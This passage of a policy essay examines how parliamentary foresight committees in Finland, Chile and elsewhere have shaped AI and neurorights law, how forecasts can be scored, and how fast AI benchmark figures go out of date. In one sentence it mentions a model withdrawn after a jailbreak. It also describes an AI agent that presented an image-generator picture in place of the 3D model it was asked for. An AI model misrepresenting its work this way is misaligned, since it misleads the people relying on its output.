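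Members also carry what they learned into more powerful jobs, a route that Koskimaa and Raunio mention but don't treat as a separate mechanism. Two former members of the Finnish committee became prime minister, and interviewees said that both continued to promote the committee's themes. The best example for AI is Dragoș Tudorache, who chaired the European Parliament's AIDA committee before he helped negotiate the AI Act.

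Finland's committee has also commented formally on EU proposals. Höyssä said that when the European Commission presented five proposals on AI or digital policy, the Eduskunta's EU affairs committee asked for the Committee for the Future's view, and parliament had the statement translated and sent to Brussels. There is no evidence that the statement changed any of the proposals.

Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that the committee's direct effects on policy have been "selective at best". They add that larger effects would be hard to prove because the same ministries run the government's foresight and prepare its ordinary policy, so an idea that passes between the two leaves little trace.

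### Telling influence from coincidence

A law that follows a report might have passed without it. Germany, for example, had already included extra money for AI in a stimulus package when the inquiry commission reported.

Citations are also poor evidence of influence. CCS hosts slides on Chile's AI bill that credit EU rules, UNESCO and OECD principles, the Senate committee and its counterpart in the Chamber of Deputies. Both committees had to examine the bill, so crediting them might have helped the government even if they had not influenced the text. In the European Parliament's robotics resolution, members cited STOA's study, but The National Law Review traces the resolution to the reports of RoboLaw, a research project on law and robotics. Both could have contributed, and the citation doesn't show how much each did. A body's own account of its influence is even weaker evidence. In EPTA's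 comparative table, the Finnish committee lists its most important impact as "having and using visionary power", a claim that no evidence could refute.

Long lists are also likely to include some successes by chance. If each of a hundred technologies independently had a one-in-twenty chance of becoming important, the list would contain five successes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Picking out the winners afterwards therefore does not show that the Finnish rankings were accurate. A better test would be to check whether the technologies ranked in the top 25 spread further than those in the bottom 25, and what the list left out, such as programs that write text.

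Four kinds of evidence would make influence more likely than coincidence:

- The body made its case before officials had decided to act, as well as before the law passed.
- The law contains something distinctive that the officials could not easily have taken from elsewhere.
- A named person or document connects the body's work to the text.
- Comparable places without such a body did not do the same thing.

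OTA's 1986 privacy study does well on the second count, because nobody else in government had collected its figures. It does less well on the first, because members of Congress were already holding hearings on computer matching. Hanretty and Koskimaa's before-and-after study of Finnish members' speeches is a model for the fourth. Researchers cannot rerun the making of a law, but they can make a rough comparison with other countries.

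### Chile's two claims

Chile's committee has two claims to success, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is the national AI policy. According to the decree's history, three ministries compared foreign AI strategies in the first half of 2019 and persuaded President Sebastián Piñera to order a Chilean one. The ministry's *Consulta pública de inteligencia artificial* (2021) dates his order to August, a month before the senators published their paper.

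On those dates the committee came second, but its technical group had been working since March. In June, El Mercurio's *Países se alinean hacia la inteligencia artificial* (2019) reported that the group was preparing a proposal for the government, so ministers could have known about it. In *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia*, Andrea Rodríguez names the committee's diagnosis as one reason for the president's order. She sat on the ministry's advisory committee, so she was well placed to know. Her account can't be exact, because the senators had not yet published the diagnosis when the president gave the order, but ministers may have heard their conclusions in private.

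The comparison with other countries is a stronger reason to doubt the committee's influence, because it suggests that Chile would probably have written an AI policy anyway. Rodríguez cites a 2021 Stanford University report that counted 32 countries with AI strategies and 22 more preparing them. Koskimaa and Raunio found futures bodies in only ten legislatures, so at least 22 of those 32 countries had adopted a strategy without one. Mexico had a strategy in 2018, and Uruguay put one out for consultation in 2019, two years before its parliament created a futures committee.

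The committee did affect who wrote the policy, through the two academics. It may also have affected whether a ministry existed to write it, because *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* credits the committee with helping to create the science ministry in 2018. That influence is less direct than adding a clause to a policy, but possibly more important.

Chile's neurorights amendment is the strongest claimed success of any body covered here, and it meets most of the criteria. The committee's own members proposed it, so its connection to the committee is direct. No other constitution mentioned brain activity, so Chile was not following a trend.

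The warning, however, came largely from outside the committee. Rafael Yuste and his colleagues had published it in 2017. The Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Chile* describes joint work with the Senate, the science minister and the Catholic University, coordinated by Girardi's committee. The foundation is a campaign group with reason to flatter its allies, but the account is plausible. The committee helped turn a scientist's warning into constitutional law, which few of the other bodies have done with any warning.

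The amendment also has less to do with AI than is commonly thought. The companion bill contained protection from biased algorithms, the neuroright closest to the senators' 2019 concerns, according to Directorio Legislativo's *The Senate moves forward with a novel regulation* (2021). Deputies were still hearing experts on that bill in April 2026.

Enforcement also has a gap. After the Supreme Court told Chile's health authority to examine the Emotiv headset, the authority concluded in 2024 that the headset was not a medical device and so lay outside its ordinary powers. Such a headset's software can turn brain signals into scores or profiles of the wearer, and Chilean law does not make clear who should supervise these scores and profiles, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*.

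## Institutional features that help a legislature act before a technology spreads

Chile's senators could add protection for brain activity to the constitution because members of their committee can propose and vote on legislation. Most foresight bodies lack that power, so their supporters rely on other features, such as permanent staff or a government duty to reply. There is little evidence on which of these features work. Boston, Bagnall and Barry (2020, *Enhancing long-term governance*) examined how New Zealand's parliament scrutinises the government's long-term planning. They interviewed nearly 60 people, including 14 sitting members, and surveyed other Commonwealth parliaments. They found no "silver bullets" and warned that what works in one country may fail in another.

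Only two of the eleven bodies compared here have a strong link to a law, which is too few to isolate the effect of any one feature statistically. The cases do show where a feature helped, where it made no difference, and what drawbacks it had.

### Permanence and staff

A permanent body can ask ministers what became of its advice, which the Lords committee of 2018 could not do after it dissolved. The House of Commons lost its permanent science committee in 1979, when it reorganised its select committees to mirror government departments, and did not restore it until 1992. According to *Embedding science scrutiny mechanisms in the UK Parliament*, the gap spurred a small group of members to push for a unit modelled on OTA, and their campaign led to POST.

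Permanent status does not guarantee that an advisory body will survive. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment after 23 years. Italy's parliament lost its advisory body in 2009, when the chair left parliament, and Denmark's advisory body lost its funding in 2011, apparently through an oversight in the budget. Finnish members reconfirm their committee at the start of every electoral term, when they approve the chamber's standing orders.

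POST and France's OPECST have lasted by avoiding different dangers. POST's analysts cover controversial subjects such as migration and housing but recommend nothing, and an attempt to cut their funding in 2012 failed. OPECST's members recommend policies but keep mostly to scientific and technical questions. Neither approach is completely safe. The Heritage Foundation attacked OTA's paper on missile defence even though OTA also avoided recommendations.

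A lasting body may still miss what matters, as STOA did with general-purpose models after 35 years of work.

Staff need not cost much. POST has about a dozen advisers and hosts more than 30 doctoral students a year. Outside organisations pay the students, but each stays only three months. Members' time is scarcer. New Zealand's parliament has only 120 members, some of whom already sit on two or three committees, so Boston and colleagues suggest shrinking existing committees to free members for a new one.

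### Control of the agenda

A committee that waits for a bill usually takes up AI after a ministry has decided how to regulate it. Koskimaa and Raunio argue that foresight under tight government control becomes reactive and follows day-to-day politics. Chile's senators chose to study AI in March 2019 without needing a referral, four years before anyone introduced the country's AI bill.

The same freedom lets members choose topics other than AI. Uruguay's committee picked the future of work for 2022, and Finland's applied its technology method to genetic engineering and the pandemic in the two years before ChatGPT's release. Both choices were defensible, but neither committee had to explain why a fast-moving technology could wait.

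Studies that committees request have influenced legislation more often than studies they did not request. For example, the Senate committee that handled the bill on computer matching had helped to request OTA's 1986 privacy study. When nobody has requested a study, there may be no committee ready to use it. But requests tend to follow the news, so the sensible compromise is to reserve part of the staff's time for subjects that no committee has asked about.

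### A duty to reply by a deadline

Boston and colleagues place much of their hope in "procedural triggers", rules that start scrutiny automatically. They reviewed 30 inquiries by New Zealand committees between late 2011 and late 2018 and found that members considered long-term issues only occasionally and unsystematically. The existing triggers, two government statements on public finances and investment, occurred once every four years. A proposed duty would require departments to publish long-term briefings at least once every three years. Boston and colleagues wanted these to appear in the first year of a parliamentary term, when members still have time to act.

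Finland shows that a rule requiring governments to report on long-term challenges can last without much legal force. In 1992 Eero Paloheimo, a Green member, proposed the requirement in a motion signed by 167 of the chamber's 200 members. He wanted it in the constitution, but according to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, the constitutional committee advised against this and the chamber accepted a resolution instead. Paloheimo and his allies had chosen a type of report that could never lead to a confidence vote, so governments had little reason to resist. Brazil's committee has no such reporting arrangement and communicates with the government mainly through hearings.

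Ministers who must reply to a committee can still reject its recommendations, as British ministers did with most of the Lords' 2022 report on police algorithms. A deadline doesn't help if the request is vague, because officials can meet it with a vague answer. The Lithuanian rule requires ministries to report what they have done, not just give an opinion. Each additional recommendation takes up more of officials' time, so a committee that uses this rule would do well to make few.

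### A link to the committees that write law

*Towards Long-Term Governance*, a Finnish white paper by the Long-term governance hub, uses the term "impact gap" for the distance between knowledge of the future and actual decisions. It draws on a 2022 OECD study, which found that foresight had limited influence on decisions in Finland despite the country's strong institutions. Officials, researchers and campaigners at a workshop for the paper blamed short-term pressures, weak foresight skills, and institutions' scattered use of foresight. The hub recommends involving the intended users before analysts choose their questions.

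Parliaments can link a foresight committee to other committees through shared members, as STOA does. Finland's committee can also send opinions to other committees. According to the Rathenau Instituut interview, the education and transport committees regularly handle subjects on which its view is relevant. The philosopher Simon Caney would go much further and let a Finnish-style committee scrutinise every policy initiative before parliament.

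Existing committees would probably resist Caney's proposal, as they did in Germany, where their resistance defeated a futures committee. If adopted, the proposal might not last, just as the powers to delay laws in Israel and Hungary did not.

Work on bills also leaves less time for foresight. Boston and colleagues found that New Zealand's committees, which were set up partly to investigate government policy, spend so much time on legislation that they conduct few substantial inquiries. A committee for the future with the same workload might soon resemble them. Giving it the right to offer an opinion, which the lead committee must answer in its own report, would take less time and threaten fewer colleagues.

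### Dated forecasts with scores

None of the bodies compared here is known to publish probabilities regularly and check them afterwards. Finland's government declined to attach probabilities to its four scenarios. The Lords' forecast of 2024 gave a date but used the word "unlikely", which one reader may take to mean 5 per cent and another 30 per cent.

The Brier score, devised for weather forecasts in 1950, would make such judgments comparable. The forecaster states a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is later recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

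score = (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Remote Labor Index, launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Suppose an office had been asked that month whether any agent would reach 20 per cent by the end of 2026. One did, so an analyst who had given this a 10 per cent chance would score 0.81, and one who had given it a 60 per cent chance would score 0.16.

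Members need dozens of forecasts to tell whether an office is careful or just lucky. If an office correctly gives a 10 per cent chance to each of five unrelated developments, there is still a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of them happens. With thirty such forecasts, that chance falls to about 4 per cent, so if none happened, it would suggest that the office exaggerates.

This method cannot test a forecast of catastrophe in time to be useful. An office can instead forecast intermediate steps, such as when government testers will first see a model complete a particular kind of cyberattack without help. Publishing numbers is also politically risky, because opponents can quote the ones that prove wrong. An office that depends on support from every party may prefer to state its forecasts in words.

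Members can test a law against several possible futures even when nobody can sensibly estimate how likely each one is. *Anticipatory Governance* (Boston, 2016) describes regular "stress tests" of existing policies against a range of scenarios. Testing the EU's 2021 AI proposal against a scenario in which one model had hundreds of uses would have exposed the proposal's main gap without anyone having to predict ChatGPT.

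### Evidence from unreleased models

Legislators who see only finished products learn what a model can do at the same time as the public. Evidence from pre-release tests would give them more time to act, and Britain's AI Security Institute has shown how informative such tests can be. But the British case also suggests that technical evidence improves laws politicians already want to pass, rather than persuading them to legislate. British ministers and committees had better evidence on frontier models than almost any other government and parliament, yet no law followed, while the EU adopted its rules without a comparable testing body.

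Interpreting the evidence also takes expertise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, written by the researchers who run the Remote Labor Index, describes an agent asked to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude. A member shown only the picture would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the agent's work.

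Few parliaments could afford their own testing laboratory. It would be cheaper to give a committee a legal right to the government testers' results, in closed session where necessary, and have parliament's own analysts explain them. Britain's Parliament had a similar problem in the pandemic, when members relied on government advisers and on minutes that appeared late. In *Scrutiny of government has been weak, but researchers can help it improve*, Chris Tyler, a former director of POST, proposed putting the office on call day and night to summarise new research for a fast-moving Commons committee. With confidential access, however, members may know of a danger and be unable to mention it in debate.

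### How often a report would need updating

The Remote Labor Index can be used to estimate how quickly a parliament's information goes out of date. The test consists of 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The best score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent within about eight months of the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3 per cent.

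The score thus grew 16.5 times in 13 months, which is about four doublings, or one every 3.2 months. After *t* months it was roughly:

score = 2.5 × 2^(t/3.2)

The formula gives 14 per cent for the eighth month, close to the measured 15.8. The formula applies only to these 13 months, since no score can exceed 100 per cent. At that rate, a published figure would fall behind as follows.

| Time since the measurement | Growth in the best score |
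|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.7 times |
| 12 months | 13 times |

Finland's committee approved its conclusions on AI and young people's jobs on 22 April 2026. The best published score was then at most 4.17 per cent, and less than seven months later it was about ten times as high. The committee published the full editions of its technology ranking at intervals of five and then eight years.

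Members' information would stay within a factor of two of the current value only if no figure were more than about 3.2 months old, including the time spent writing the report. TAB's ChatGPT study was unusually fast and took ten weeks, or 2.3 months. Even at that speed, an office would have to publish a new study about every four weeks, which no parliamentary office could do.

An office could publish its indicators separately from its analysis. A single page of indicators takes little time to update each month, while a full study of who is affected and which laws apply can remain useful for a year or more. Progress also comes in jumps. In Anthropic's table, a single release roughly doubled the best score on the index, as the other three models with a score reached between 17.9 and 21.3 per cent. The office could therefore issue an extra update whenever the best score rises by, say, ten percentage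 points.

Even with perfect updates, a bill can be out of date by the time it passes. Tapio Raunio said at a seminar transcribed in the Austrian Parliament's *Time(s) and Parliaments* (2025) that several months or even a year normally pass between a bill's introduction and its adoption. If a ministry had introduced a bill on AI and employment in October 2025 that quoted the latest score, and the bill had passed a year later, the figure would by then have been wrong by a factor of roughly 13. The EU took 39 months to bring its AI Act from proposal to entry into force, and another eight months to postpone parts of it.

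The index is only one measure, and it doesn't cover cyberattacks or loss of control. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer agents better software tools than the first ones had, so part of the rise comes from the set-up. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when researchers at Epoch AI tried six leading models on their own organisation's work in November 2026, none met the standard they expect of an employee. Members would need several indicators, preferably including one that could cast doubt on the others. Automated scoring won't make these indicators cheap to produce yet. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tested ranked the models correctly but overestimated two newer ones by more than twofold.

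### Laws that can change between bills

If the figures behind a bill can change thirteenfold while it is in parliament, legislators have to decide which parts of the law should be able to change later. Maria Bertel, a constitutional lawyer who spoke at the same Austrian seminar, described one technique, writing goals and general duties into a law instead of detailed instructions. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm can cover a product that did not exist when members voted, but companies may not know what such a duty requires until a court or regulator tells them.

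A review clause requires someone to examine the law by a certain date and report to parliament. The law stays in force unless members change it, so a review carries little political risk and is easy to ignore. A review works better if the law names the reviewer, sets the questions and requires officials to collect the necessary data from the first day. In 1993 Congress received a critical review of its computer matching law, and two years later it ended the reports on how many matching programmes existed.

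A law with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses unless parliament renews it. Bertel quoted Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every law naturally expires after 19 years. With AI the period would have to be much shorter. If police permission to use face recognition lapses after three years, the police must return with evidence that it works, but a developer whose duty to report accidents will lapse only has to wait. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions, while review clauses are better for protections such as the reporting duty.

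Fixed dates make legislators act, but not always as those who set the dates intended. The EU's main rules on high-risk AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the regulation that postponed them took effect six days earlier.

Some laws contain numbers that go out of date, such as the EU's computing threshold for the most capable models. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, the threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original value after three years to cover models with the same ability. Legislators can plan for this by putting the number in an annex, naming who may change it and on what evidence, and keeping a right to object to changes.

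Parliament can delegate the power to write whole rules, as well as the power to adjust a number. It passes a statute that states the purpose and limits, and a minister or regulator fills in the details after consulting those affected. A regulator can revise a testing standard in months, and revise it again when a new model makes it obsolete.

### Whether delegation takes decisions away from parliament

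Delegating powers to a regulator raises a democratic objection, because voters can dismiss members but not a regulator. Bertel reported that some legal scholars warn against too much "future-proofing" of law because it could leave less room for democratic choice, and she values the uncertainty and even the inefficiency of parliamentary decisions. Ministers can also ask for delegated powers too late for members to examine them, as they did with Britain's amendment on AI incidents.

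If parliament refuses to delegate decisions that it cannot make in time, either companies make them or the government uses whatever emergency power it already has. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). A legislature could hardly have passed a law in three days, but it could have settled beforehand when officials may order a withdrawal, what evidence they must show and how a company can appeal.

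Boston and colleagues mention central banks as a familiar example of elected politicians deliberately giving up control over decisions that short-term pressure would distort. The comparison is limited because a central bank usually has a narrow goal that outsiders can measure, such as low inflation. Nobody has an equivalent figure for acceptable AI risk, and deciding how much danger the public should bear is a political judgment.

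Parliament can keep the judgment of which harms are unacceptable by writing those harms into the statute and delegating only the tests that detect them. It can also give the delegation an expiry date, so that the regulator has to account for its use of the power before members renew it. A veto over new rules does little if members lack the time or knowledge to use it, so a foresight committee could help by examining each proposed change and advising the chamber whether to object.

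### Governments and parties decide

Raunio, who has studied committees for the future for years, doubts that redesigning parliaments gives them much influence. In his Austrian lecture he said that parties, not parliaments, make the decisions in practice. In the discussion afterwards he said that a committee with a government majority "may not rubber-stamp the proposal, but almost". The Finnish committee's entry in EPTA's comparative table similarly reads, "The Government governs." Koskimaa and Raunio write that a committee for the future is no "magic lever".

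Chile provides the clearest evidence for this view. The same Senate committee, with the same powers and procedures, handled the AI bill under two presidents, yet the government's text changed from a European-style law with risk categories to one meant to let companies proceed without prior authorisation. Britain's committees had many of the features that reformers recommend, including the freedom to choose their inquiries and access to government testers, but ministers still declined to legislate on frontier models.

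Culture may also explain some apparent successes. Boston and colleagues attribute part of the Finnish committee's effectiveness to a cross-party commitment to evidence and a political culture that values science, and they suspect it might have struggled without them. A country that copied the committee but lacked this culture might gain little from it.

Party control matters less when a government has no firm view on a new technology, which is often the case, because a well-prepared committee can then supply one. Chile's neurorights amendment, which met almost no opposition, is an example. Institutional design also affects how quickly a government can act once it wants to. When ChatGPT made general-purpose AI a political concern, EU negotiators had already been working on an article about it for a year, while legislators elsewhere had to start by defining it.

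In *How to Make Parliaments More Influential in Policymaking*, Raunio recommends giving party groups in parliament more resources, so that they depend less on the government for information. In the lecture, he said the money should go only to the groups, and the law should forbid them to spend it on campaigns. Finland has such a law, and its party groups have used the money to hire policy specialists. If parties decide what becomes law, an AI expert in a party's own office may have more effect than one in a committee the party can ignore.

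The seminar's moderator, Christoph Konrath, objected that parties would always find ways to divert the money to the next election. Raunio admitted that he could not be certain what would happen.
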